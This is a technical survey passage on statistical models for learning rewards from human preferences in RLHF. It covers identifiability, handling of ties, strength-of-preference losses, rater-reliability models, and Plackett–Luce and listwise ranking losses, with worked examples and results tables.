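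If chains of comparisons connect all the responses, the gaps between their scores constrain one another, and only one overall constant remains free. If the responses form separate groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own free constant. In 1957, Lester Ford Jr. gave the full condition for exactly one set of finite maximum-likelihood scores to exist, up to an overall constant. However the responses are divided into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. If this condition fails, some gap is either arbitrary or infinite.

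A typical preference dataset fails Ford's test in both ways. Every ranking has an undefeated response, and responses to different prompts are never compared with each other. The InstructGPT comparisons cover about 33,000 prompts, so they leave about 33,000 additive constants undetermined, one for each prompt.

Computing scores from text largely prevents infinite scores, but it does not put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. If the toy scorer had a third feature for the length of the original Reddit post, its value would be the same for both summaries. The feature would cancel out of the difference between their scores, so no amount of data would change its weight. No weight in a large network is this isolated, and the scores for a prompt can rise or fall together as a side effect of other updates, as they did when both summaries gained. An answer about tax law that scores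 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1.

This is harmless for the RLHF objective, but it causes errors when developers compare raw scores across prompts, for example to keep every response above some threshold as training data, or to find the prompts that a model handles worst. The usual centering does not help, because it sets one constant for the whole dataset. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their reward model so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt would give each prompt its own zero point, but developers would have to choose the reference.

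Another remedy is to ask labelers to compare responses to different prompts, which links the otherwise separate sets of comparisons. Sun and colleagues recommend this mainly because, they argue, it produces more accurate labels. They assume that people judge a pair more reliably when the difference in quality is large. In one version of their model, labelers get 67.5% of pairs right when the quality of responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and 77.8% when the standard deviation is 2. Drawing the two responses from different prompts also widens the typical gap in quality.

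In their experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons did better than models trained on the same number of ordinary comparisons. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. Pairs sampled at random were nearly as similar as pairs the researchers deliberately matched.

These experiments, however, used simulated labelers. An existing "golden" reward model scored the responses, and those scores, with added noise, determined the winner. If the golden model learned from same-prompt comparisons, as most reward models do, its comparisons across prompts depend on per-prompt constants that its training never determined. Human labelers would face a different problem, because it isn't obvious how to decide whether a summary is better as a summary than a recipe is as a recipe. The study did not test whether people can make such comparisons.

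### Alternatives to Bradley–Terry

Sun and colleagues also questioned whether reward modeling needs the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score only needs the scores to put the responses in the correct order. The researchers therefore proposed ignoring the pairing and labeling each response "won" or "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from that response alone, and the predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward.

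This argument is weaker for RLHF with a KL penalty. The objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model from the reward, so the distances between rewards matter as well as their order. Stretching the top of the reward scale would move the policy further from the reference model at the same β.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 experiments with six language models, two of Anthropic's preference datasets and simulated labelers of varying reliability. They judged each reward model by using it to choose the best of 500 responses, then scoring that choice with the golden model. The classifiers generally performed better, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

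Human labels are probably noisier than that. If InstructGPT's labelers erred independently and equally often, their 72.6% agreement rate would imply an error rate of about 16%, within the range where the classifiers did better.

The result is surprising because the simulated labelers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Their probability of choosing the better response was the logistic function of a multiple of the gap. A wrong assumption about the labelers therefore cannot explain why the classifiers did better, so the explanation must be how each method handles limited and noisy data. The result may also depend on the setup, in which small networks and decision trees worked from fixed numerical summaries of the text. InstructGPT's developers trained the whole language model as the scorer, and the methods could rank differently there.

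The other main alternative is regression, in which people rate single responses and the model learns to predict the ratings. Comparisons between regression and Bradley–Terry had usually confounded the method with the data, because the two need different kinds of labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, removed this problem by collecting both kinds for the same prompts and responses. The NVIDIA-led team's annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness, and then chose between the two responses to each prompt. After the team discarded cases in which annotators disagreed too much or showed no clear overall preference, 6,766 pairs remained for training. (Their paper dates Bradley–Terry reward models to the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers of 2022, five years after Christiano and colleagues had used the formula for learning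 rewards.)

Versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were trained and tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the average accuracy over four categories.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain pairwise loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, pairs weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
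| Regression, then plain Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry, with extrapolated parameters | 94.1 |

For the model in the last row, the team moved the parameters somewhat further in the direction training had already moved them. Its score of 94.1 was the highest of more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

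On a test of this size, each score has a chance error of about half a point, so the difference between regression (93.0) and weighted Bradley–Terry (92.7) is too small to mean much. The plain loss looks worse than regression, but it did not use information about how strongly the annotators preferred one response.

The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with annotators' stated preference between them. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons captured differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to record. Ratings, however, place responses to different prompts on a common scale, to the extent that annotators apply the same standard, and so supply the zero point that comparisons lack. RewardBench would not measure that advantage, because each of its tests compares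 two responses to the same prompt.

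## Ties, strength of preference and unreliable raters

The plain pairwise logistic loss assumes that every comparison has a winner, every label is equally certain and all raters are interchangeable. Statisticians and search engineers found ways to relax all three assumptions. Language-model researchers have recently relaxed them again, in some cases with equations that had already been published.

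### Ties

Developers often discard ties. Meta's Llama 3 team, for example, ran DPO on pairs in which one response was clearly better and dropped pairs of similar responses. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper objected to ignoring ties, arguing that a vote of "no preference" also carries information.

Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge perceives the gap between two scores, $d=s_i-s_j$, with some noise, and declares a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold $\alpha$. This gives

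$$P(i\text{ wins})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

Roger Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. He wanted the odds of $i$ winning rather than $j$ to stay at $e^{d}$, as in Luce's choice rule, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. His formulas are

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}+2\nu e^{(s_i+s_j)/2}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu e^{(s_i+s_j)/2}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}+2\nu e^{(s_i+s_j)/2}}.$$

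Setting $\alpha$ or $\nu$ to zero gives the Bradley–Terry model. Equally good items tie half the time when $\alpha=\log 3$ (about 1.10) or $\nu=1$.

| Gap | Model | Better item wins | Tie | Worse item wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% |
| 3 | Davidson | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% |

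Discarding ties is safe if Davidson's model is right, but not if Rao and Kupper's is. At a reward gap of 1 in Davidson's model, the better item wins 73% of the decisive votes, so a Bradley–Terry fit to those votes still recovers a gap of 1. In Rao and Kupper's model it wins 81% of them, and the same fit gives a gap of 1.47. The usual alternative, counting a tie as half a win for each side, shrinks the gap to 0.77 under Rao–Kupper and 0.50 under Davidson. How ties are handled doesn't change which item ranks higher, but it can stretch or shrink the reward scale, which matters under a KL penalty.

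In 2024, Jinsong Liu, Dongdong Ge and Ruihao Zhu put Rao and Kupper's formula into the loss for a reward model and proved that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preference. The same year, Chen, Yang and colleagues put both formulas into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. The change is the same in both settings, except that $d$ is a difference between scores for a reward model and between log ratios for DPO.

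For their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Ordinary DPO requires a winner in every pair, and adding the ties to its training data made the translations worse. The versions with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula, trained on both clear pairs and ties, translated as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

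The DPO variants were also better at recognizing ties. At one setting, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 33% of new ties and the Rao–Kupper version identified 72%, although accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. The reasons to keep ties are less drift and better-calibrated scores, since the translations were no better than those from discarding ties. No person labeled these pairs as ties, so the experiments don't show what human "no preference" votes would add.

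### What a draw between chatbots means

Both tie models predict fewer ties as the gap grows. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for votes between pairs of chatbots. They used three public datasets, the largest with 106,000 votes, and 30–40% of the votes were ties. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings.

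Skipping rating updates after draws improved predictions, even though draws were still among the outcomes to be predicted. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across four rating systems. With Elo ratings on a dataset of search assistants, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from leaving out draws in particular.

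Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were less common only in the tenth of pairings with the largest gap, and only by 4–11%. The researchers concluded that a draw usually reflects an easy question, which both models answer well, and is poor evidence that the models are equally capable.

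This is a reason not to move two models' ratings closer together after a draw, but it does not apply to reward models. If two models both correctly name the capital of France, their answers are equally good, and a reward model should score them about the same. The gap in Rao and Kupper's formula is then between two responses, and it can be zero even when the models that wrote them differ greatly.

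A draw can also mean that both answers are poor. Chatbot Arena has one button for a tie and another for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. An analyst who combined the two buttons and fitted a single $\nu$ would find that it rose over time only because voters had become harder to please.

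### Strength of preference

Raters can often say how much better one response is than another. For *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, Cohere asked annotators to choose between "much better", "slightly better" and "tie". The company then merged "much better" with "slightly better" and counted ties as half a win, because the full scale did not change how its models ranked. In reward-model training, however, the distances between scores matter.

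RankNet's adjustable target, the probability $\bar p$ that the first item is better, can record how strong a preference was. Written out in full, the loss is

$$-\bar p\log\sigma(d)-(1-\bar p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The push on the score gap $d$ is $\bar p-\sigma(d)$, which is zero when the predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ equals the target $\bar p$. This happens at a gap of 0.41 for a target of 0.6 and at 2.94 for a target of 0.95. A tie has a target of 0.5, so it pulls the two scores together, just as counting it as half a win does.

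Eric Mitchell proposed label smoothing for DPO in 2023 as a defense against wrong labels. It uses RankNet's formula with $\bar p=1-\varepsilon$ for every pair. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, training stops widening a gap once it reaches 2.20. Because $\bar p$ is the same for every pair, it cannot show that one preference was stronger than another.

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, gave each comparison its own target probability, as RankNet's loss allows. They had language models grade both answers in each pair on a ten-point scale and converted the difference in grades, $s$, to a target of $\sigma(bs)$, choosing $b$ to fit human votes. With $b=0.5$, a win by 8 to 2 becomes a target of 95% and a win by 9 to 8 a target of 62%, whereas win-or-loss labels would treat the two alike.

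Across eight judges, the soft targets cut the average error in estimating human-vote ratings from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points but barely changed the order of the models. Hard labels had exaggerated the rating gaps between models, because they count a judge's slight but consistent preference for one model as a long run of full wins. Kargi and Salinas do not cite RankNet.

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team instead used strength of preference to set a margin in the loss. Its raters marked the preferred response as significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better, and the team subtracted a larger margin $m$ from the score difference $d$ for stronger preferences, giving the loss $-\log\sigma(d-m)$. The team tried two sets of margins, and the larger set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table compares the methods on a pair whose preferred response already scores 2 points higher.

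| Method | Loss | Push at a gap of 2 | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise loss | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.12 | None |
| Soft target or label smoothing, $\bar p=0.9$ | $-\bar p\log\sigma(d)-(1-\bar p)\log\sigma(-d)$ | 0.02 | 2.20 |
| Margin, $m=1$ | $-\log\sigma(d-m)$ | 0.27 | None |
| Weight, $w=2$ | $-w\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.24 | None |

A soft target specifies how large the gap between the two responses' rewards should be, while a margin keeps pushing the gap wider however large it gets, and pushes harder when the preference is strong. This makes the margin closer to the weighted loss in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference.

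The margin loss also uses Rao and Kupper's formula for a win, with $m$ in place of $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues noticed the same resemblance in ODPO, a version of DPO with an offset for strength of preference. In Rao and Kupper's model, however, a higher threshold makes wins less likely and ties more likely, and ties pull scores together. Llama 2's loss has no term for ties, so even its "negligibly better" pairs, which have a margin of zero, push the scores apart.

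Statisticians had extended the threshold model to graded preferences by 1992, when Alan Agresti published on the subject. If "slightly better" means a perceived gap between 1 and 2, that label fits best when the true gap is 1.5, and training on it would reduce any larger gap. Only the strongest grade, which has no upper limit, gives a loss function of the same form as Llama 2's.

### Raters of unequal reliability

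Crowdsourcing made careless raters a practical problem, since people paid per answer can earn more by clicking quickly. In 2013, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft proposed Crowd-BT, a model that estimates raters' reliability together with the items' scores. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) named web search as one application. Crowd-BT gives rater $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1:

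$$P(k\text{ prefers }i)=\eta_k\,\sigma(d)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-d).$$

A rater with $\eta_k=1$ follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with $\eta_k=0.5$ chooses at random, and one with $\eta_k=0$ reverses every answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, addressed the same problem in votes on chatbots. They gave each rater a slope, $\theta_k$, which multiplies the gap:

$$P(k\text{ prefers }i)=\sigma(\theta_k d).$$

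The two equations describe different kinds of unreliability. A Crowd-BT rater with $\eta_k=0.8$ and an am-ELO rater with $\theta_k=0.57$ both pick the better item 64% of the time at a gap of 1. At a gap of 5, the Crowd-BT rater is right 80% of the time and can never do better, while the am-ELO rater is right 95% of the time. Crowd-BT suits people who click the wrong button or answer dishonestly, and am-ELO's slope suits people who miss fine distinctions but notice large ones.

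The models also differ in how strongly a surprising vote affects the estimated score gap. If either rater chooses an item that trails by 5, Crowd-BT treats the vote as a probable slip, and the gradient on the gap is only 0.02. The gradient is 0.54 in am-ELO, which does not model slips.

Liu and colleagues tested their model, am-ELO, on data from Chatbot Arena. The dataset had 33,000 conversations, but they needed raters with at least 50 votes each, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes. On a measure of predictive accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, am-ELO scored 0.758 and ordinary Elo 0.749. The difference is not much larger than the reported variation of about 0.007 in each score.

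The gains were larger when the researchers corrupted some raters' votes, for example by reversing them. The model's rankings were then about 30% as inconsistent as those of the other methods, and the model scored at least 90% on a standard measure of how well it detected the corrupted raters. Public votes on chatbots are hard to use this way because most people vote too rarely for anyone to estimate their reliability.

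The am-ELO paper cites neither Crowd-BT nor *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), which had already presented the slope equation and compared it with Crowd-BT's. Jin and colleagues derived the equation by assuming that each rater perceives the items' scores with a different amount of noise. Liu and colleagues adapted it from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models how test-takers answer questions. This difference is some evidence that Liu and colleagues derived the equation independently.

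The equation appeared again in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, by Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), which applies it to language models acting as judges. Xu and colleagues cite Crowd-BT but reject it because such judges rarely behave like dishonest workers. They cite neither am-ELO nor the 2019 paper. In their test on Chatbot Arena conversations, estimating a slope for each judge raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first.

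Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compared the two kinds of model directly. On 250,249 judgments of which of two photographed people was older, plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, while Crowd-BT and the slope models each ordered 79.2% correctly. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which left little to correct. On a smaller set of judgments about reading difficulty, Crowd-BT scored 70.0%, the slope models about 69.5% and Bradley–Terry 68.0%. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the photograph data, up to 44% of all workers, the slope models did best and plain Bradley–Terry got much worse. Modeling reliability therefore seems most useful when nobody has screened the raters.

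### Error or taste

How old a person is has a right answer, but which summary of a Reddit post is best may not. If most raters like detailed summaries and one consistently prefers short ones, that rater will often disagree with the majority without making any mistakes. All of these models would treat that disagreement as low reliability.

Crowd-BT may give the dissenting rater an $\eta_k$ below 0.5, and the rater's vote for a short summary then counts as evidence against that summary. A negative slope in am-ELO has the same effect, and Liu and colleagues recommend warning or excluding raters who have one. They also suggest rewarding raters in proportion to their estimated ability, which would in effect reward agreement with the majority. Xu and colleagues allow only positive slopes, so their model can ignore a dissenting judge's votes but cannot reverse them. They caution that a slope measures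 agreement with the fitted ranking and does not guarantee correctness.

In am-ELO, the model explicitly relies on the majority of raters to determine which end of the ranking is the top. The votes alone cannot determine this, because reversing the sign of every score and every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues set the direction by requiring the slopes to add up to 1, on the assumption that most raters are responsible. Without that rule, five runs from random starting points produced one ranking twice and its exact reverse three times.

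Asking raters to judge the same pair twice would help distinguish careless raters, who would often switch answers, from raters with unusual taste, who would usually repeat their choice. Crowd-BT and the slope models cannot represent this difference because they give each rater a single number and use the same underlying scores for all raters.

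## Learning from whole rankings instead of pairs

When an InstructGPT labeler ranked nine responses, the developers turned that ranking into 36 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, but the pairwise loss counts the third result as a separate judgment. Statisticians already had a probability model for whole rankings, and search engineers had built training losses on it in 2007 and 2008.

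### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top down. The judge picks the best item by Luce's choice rule, in proportion to exponentiated scores, then picks the best of the remaining items by the same rule, and continues until none are left. If $s_{(k)}$ is the score of the item in place $k$, the probability of a ranking of $K$ items is

$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_{(j)}}}.$$

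The last factor is always 1, because only one item is left. Minus the logarithm of this probability is the training loss:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_{(j)}}-s_{(k)}\Big].$$

When each score is a weighted sum of features, the model is also called the rank-ordered logit. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) traces this name to papers from 1981 and 1987.

Suppose three summaries of the beach post, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The chance that A comes first is $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, or 0.665. The chance that B then beats C is 0.731. The correct order therefore has a probability of 0.486 and a loss of 0.72. The exact reverse, C, B, A, has a probability of 0.024.

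The pairwise losses for the same ranking are 0.31 for A over B, 0.31 for B over C and 0.13 for A over C, which add up to 0.75. This corresponds to a probability of 0.471, which is too low because the calculation treats the three comparisons as independent. Independent comparisons could be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, or all three reversed. The calculation gives these two outcomes a combined probability of 13%, although neither is possible in a ranking.

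With only two items, the product reduces to $e^{s_{(1)}}/(e^{s_{(1)}}+e^{s_{(2)}})$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss is the pairwise logistic loss.

The loss that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 is the first factor for $K=4$. They asked labelers only for the best of four continuations, so their data don't show how the other three ranked. They offered four options instead of two to get more use out of each prompt a labeler read. A full ranking would have given them more information. If the four texts are about equally good, the Plackett–Luce model implies that one full ranking is as informative about the scores as 2.6 choices of the best.

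That figure assumes that people rank the lower places as carefully as the top one. Even choosing the best of four was hard. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers 46% of the time on Reddit summaries and 38% on the sentiment task. Guessing would give 25% agreement. In 1987, the economists Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud accounted for less careful ranking of the lower places by letting the noise increase there.

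### List losses for search results

Search engineers came to whole-list losses because pairs ignored something they cared about, the position of each result on the page. In 2007 Cao, Qin and colleagues, in *Learning to Rank*, argued that ranking is a prediction about a list, and that training on pairs overlooks this. They introduced ListNet, which turns both the relevance grades and the model's scores into probability distributions and brings the two together. Comparing distributions over every possible order is impractical, since ten documents have 3,628,800 orders, so in practice ListNet compares only the chances of coming first:

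$$-\sum_i \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}\,\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $y_i$ is the grade of document $i$ and $s_i$ its score. With two documents, this is RankNet's loss with a soft target of $\sigma(y_1-y_2)$. With all the target probability on one item, it is Ziegler and colleagues' loss.

In *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (2008), Xia, Liu and colleagues proposed ListMLE, a simpler method that maximizes the probability of the correct order. They introduced the formula as a new loss for ranking, then noted that the distribution "turns out to be a Plackett-Luce model", citing a statistics textbook. The computation required grows only linearly with the number of documents, and ListMLE outperformed ListNet in their experiments.

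Zhu and Klabjan's main criticism of ListNet, in *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020), was that it can penalize scores that rank documents correctly but are too far apart. In an extreme case they give, for two documents with grades of 2 and 1, the correctly ordered scores 20 and 1 have a ListNet loss of 5.11, while the reversed scores 1 and 2 have a loss of only 1.04. This is a defect for a search engine, which needs only the order, but it can be useful in reward modeling because a finite target gap, like RankNet's soft targets, keeps the gaps between scores from growing without limit.

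ListMLE has weaknesses of its own. Relevance grades contain many ties, and the method has to choose an arbitrary order among documents with the same grade. It also gives the choice between the last two documents the same standing as the choice of the first. Few people read to the bottom of a results page, so search engineers judged their systems by measures that favor the top. The best known is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Bruch (2021), in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, gives its usual definition:

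$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\text{rank}_i)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}.$$

In DCG, a document's contribution counts in full in first place, at 63% in second and at 29% in tenth. Swapping a grade 3 document with an irrelevant one directly above it raises DCG by 2.58 if they are in first and second place, but by only 0.08 if they are in ninth and tenth.

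Gradient descent cannot maximize NDCG directly. A small change in the scores usually leaves the order as it was, so the derivative is zero, and at the moment when two documents change places it is undefined. Burges, Ragno and Le (2006), in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, avoided the problem with LambdaRank, which specifies the push on each pair of scores without first writing down a loss. The push on a pair is RankNet's push multiplied by the change in NDCG from swapping the two documents:

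$$(1-p_{ij})\,\big|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}\big|.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the predicted probability that the better document is ranked above the worse one. A mistake at the top of the page gets a larger correction than the same mistake at the bottom.

LambdaRank worked well, but no one could fully explain why. Burges reported in 2010 that models built with LambdaMART, a version based on decision trees, had won the main track of that year's Yahoo learning-to-rank competition, and Bruch still called it the state of the art in 2021. Google researchers proposed a loss function for it in 2018, called LambdaLoss, but Bruch objected that the function is not differentiable. ListMLE has a sound probability model, but Bruch also pointed out that its loss has no connection to NDCG, so training with it can optimize the wrong objective.

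### Whether a ranking can be cut into pairs

Statisticians call converting rankings into pairs "rank breaking". The main question is whether the resulting estimates are consistent, meaning they approach the true scores as the number of rankings grows.

Using every pair from complete rankings is consistent if the Plackett–Luce model holds. Under that model, the chance that A places above B is $\sigma(s_A-s_B)$, whatever else is in the list. In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, the three orders that put A above B have probabilities of 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, which add up to the Bradley–Terry probability of 0.731. Training on pairs stops when the predicted rate for each pair matches the observed one, so it converges to the true scores. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains that one can treat the pairs as Bradley–Terry data, although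 this ignores the dependence between pairs from the same ranking.

InstructGPT's method loses some precision. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that the method's estimates converge, but that the full Plackett–Luce loss makes better use of large datasets. Their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if InstructGPT's developers had trained only the last layer of the reward model.

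Splitting rankings into pairs loses little precision for rankings of the length that InstructGPT used. When all the responses are equally good, the variance formulas imply that splitting needs about 4% more rankings to reach the same precision if each ranking has three responses, and about 14% more if each has nine.

Weighting the pairs can recover much of the accuracy lost by splitting a ranking into pairs. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, divide each pair's weight by the number of items ranked below the higher item in the pair. In a ranking of nine, each of the top item's eight pairs has a weight of 1/8, and the pair between the last two has a weight of 1. They simulated people who ranked the top items in sets of 128, drawn from 1,024 items. The weighted pairs estimated the scores as accurately as the full likelihood, and more accurately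 than unweighted pairs. InstructGPT, by contrast, weighted all the pairs within a ranking equally.

Pairs can even be the safer choice when the Plackett–Luce model is wrong. The model is equivalent to adding independent random noise to each score and sorting the results. Responses sampled from one language model are often near-copies of each other, and a reader who likes one will like the other, so the noise in their scores is not independent. Suppose readers rank three summaries, A, B and A′, where A′ is a copy of A with one comma moved. If half of readers prefer A to B and half prefer B to A, B will come first half the time and last half the time. B wins half of its comparisons with each rival, so a fit to the pairs correctly scores all three summaries equally. The Plackett–Luce fit to the full rankings puts B 0.25 below the others and predicts that it beats A only 44% of the time.

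More flexible ranking models need more data. *Generalized Engression Models* introduces one that does not assume the Plackett–Luce form. In one simulation, the noise followed the Plackett–Luce model, but the true scores were not a weighted sum of the features. A Plackett–Luce model with weighted-sum scores still predicted rankings better when trained on 500 observations, but the flexible model did better with 10,000.

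### Keeping the best response and one other

DPO and reward-model training both take pairs, so developers often keep only two responses from a longer ranking. Depending on which two they keep, this can introduce a bias that using all the pairs avoids.

The table shows what happens if an unlimited number of people rank A, B and C according to the Plackett–Luce model with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a developer then fits a Bradley–Terry model to selected pairs.

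| Pairs kept from each ranking | Estimated gap, A to B | Estimated gap, B to C | Estimated gap, A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Best against each of the others | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Best against one other, chosen at random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Best against worst | 1.81 | 1.19 | 3.00 |
| Best against second best | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Each of the others against the worst | 1.52 | 1.05 | 2.58 |

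Keeping the best and the worst exaggerates the gaps between responses because which pairs are kept depends on the ranking. C ranks above A in 12% of rankings, but C comes first and A last only when the whole order is reversed, which happens in just 2.4%. The developer therefore sees far fewer upsets than occurred. Keeping the top two understates the gaps, because it keeps a pair only when the two responses ranked close together.

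Hossein Azari Soufiani and colleagues found the general rule in 2013. As Khetan and Oh describe it, a developer who compares an item with anything ranked below it must compare it with everything ranked below it, and weight those comparisons equally. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves the same condition for a related family of estimators and shows that using only the best and worst items violates it. Choosing a lower-ranked response at random satisfies the rule on average, since each one is equally likely to be chosen.

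The rule also covers incomplete rankings. If labelers mark only the worst response, every pair that follows from their answer is correct, but the estimates are still biased (last row of the table). Khetan and Oh's warning that using all pairs can give inconsistent estimates applies to incomplete rankings like these, not to InstructGPT's complete ones.

Researchers have used both ways of choosing a second response. For Hugging Face's Zephyr model in 2023, GPT-4 graded four responses to each prompt, and the developers kept the best and a random one of the other three. They chose the second at random to make the data more varied and the task harder, but doing so also avoids the bias. In their work on ties, Chen and colleagues took the best and worst of 32 translations.

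The best-against-worst reward estimates preserve the order in this example but stretch the full range from 2 to 3. With the same KL penalty, a policy would then move further from the reference model, roughly as if β were a third smaller. Developers may accept this to get more reliable labels, since people rarely confuse the best response with the worst. The calculation assumes a judge who sometimes ranks the same responses differently. If an automatic metric always ranks them the same way, there are no true odds to recover, and the choice of pairs mainly determines which differences the model learns about.

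### List losses return for language models

The paper that introduced DPO in 2023 included a version for whole rankings, based on the Plackett–Luce model, but reported no experiments with it. The same year, Feifan Song and colleagues developed preference ranking optimization (PRO), which trains the policy on ranked lists. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) matched methods for training language models to losses from search ranking, and showed that PRO and the whole-ranking version of DPO have the same loss as ListMLE.

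The LiPO team, from Google and Google DeepMind, scored responses by DPO's log ratio in every method they compared, so the methods differed only in their ranking loss. They also introduced LiPO-λ, which applies LambdaRank's weights to DPO's pairwise loss.

They tested the losses on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. A policy with 770 million parameters generated eight responses to each prompt, and a larger reward model compared every pair. Each response's label was its average chance of winning these comparisons. The table gives the share of prompts for which another language model, PaLM 2, preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

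| Language-model method | Loss | Earlier version in search | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | Cross-entropy on the chance of coming first | ListNet | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| SLiC, normalized | Pairwise hinge | Ranking SVM | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO on all pairs | Pairwise logistic | RankNet | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| PRO and the list version of DPO | Plackett–Luce | ListMLE | 67.1% | 43.3% |
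| LiPO-λ | Weighted pairwise logistic | LambdaRank | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about one point. The Plackett–Luce loss did no better than cutting the lists into pairs, so its theoretical advantage in precision made no visible difference. LiPO-λ was clearly ahead on the dialogues, but its lead on the summaries was within the margin of error. Two losses that fitted each response's label separately did much worse, with win rates of at most 49% on summaries and 26% on dialogues.

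Human raters also favored LiPO-λ. They compared one summary from each of three models and chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and PRO's 16%, and the rest were ties. For dialogues, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ led DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogues, as judged by PaLM 2.

A reward model ranked the responses in these tests. The team also trained on 2,600 prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset, each with three responses ranked by people. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of the time, DPO 25.5% and PRO 23.5%. There were only 155 test prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is two or three prompts, which is weak evidence that it does better on human rankings.

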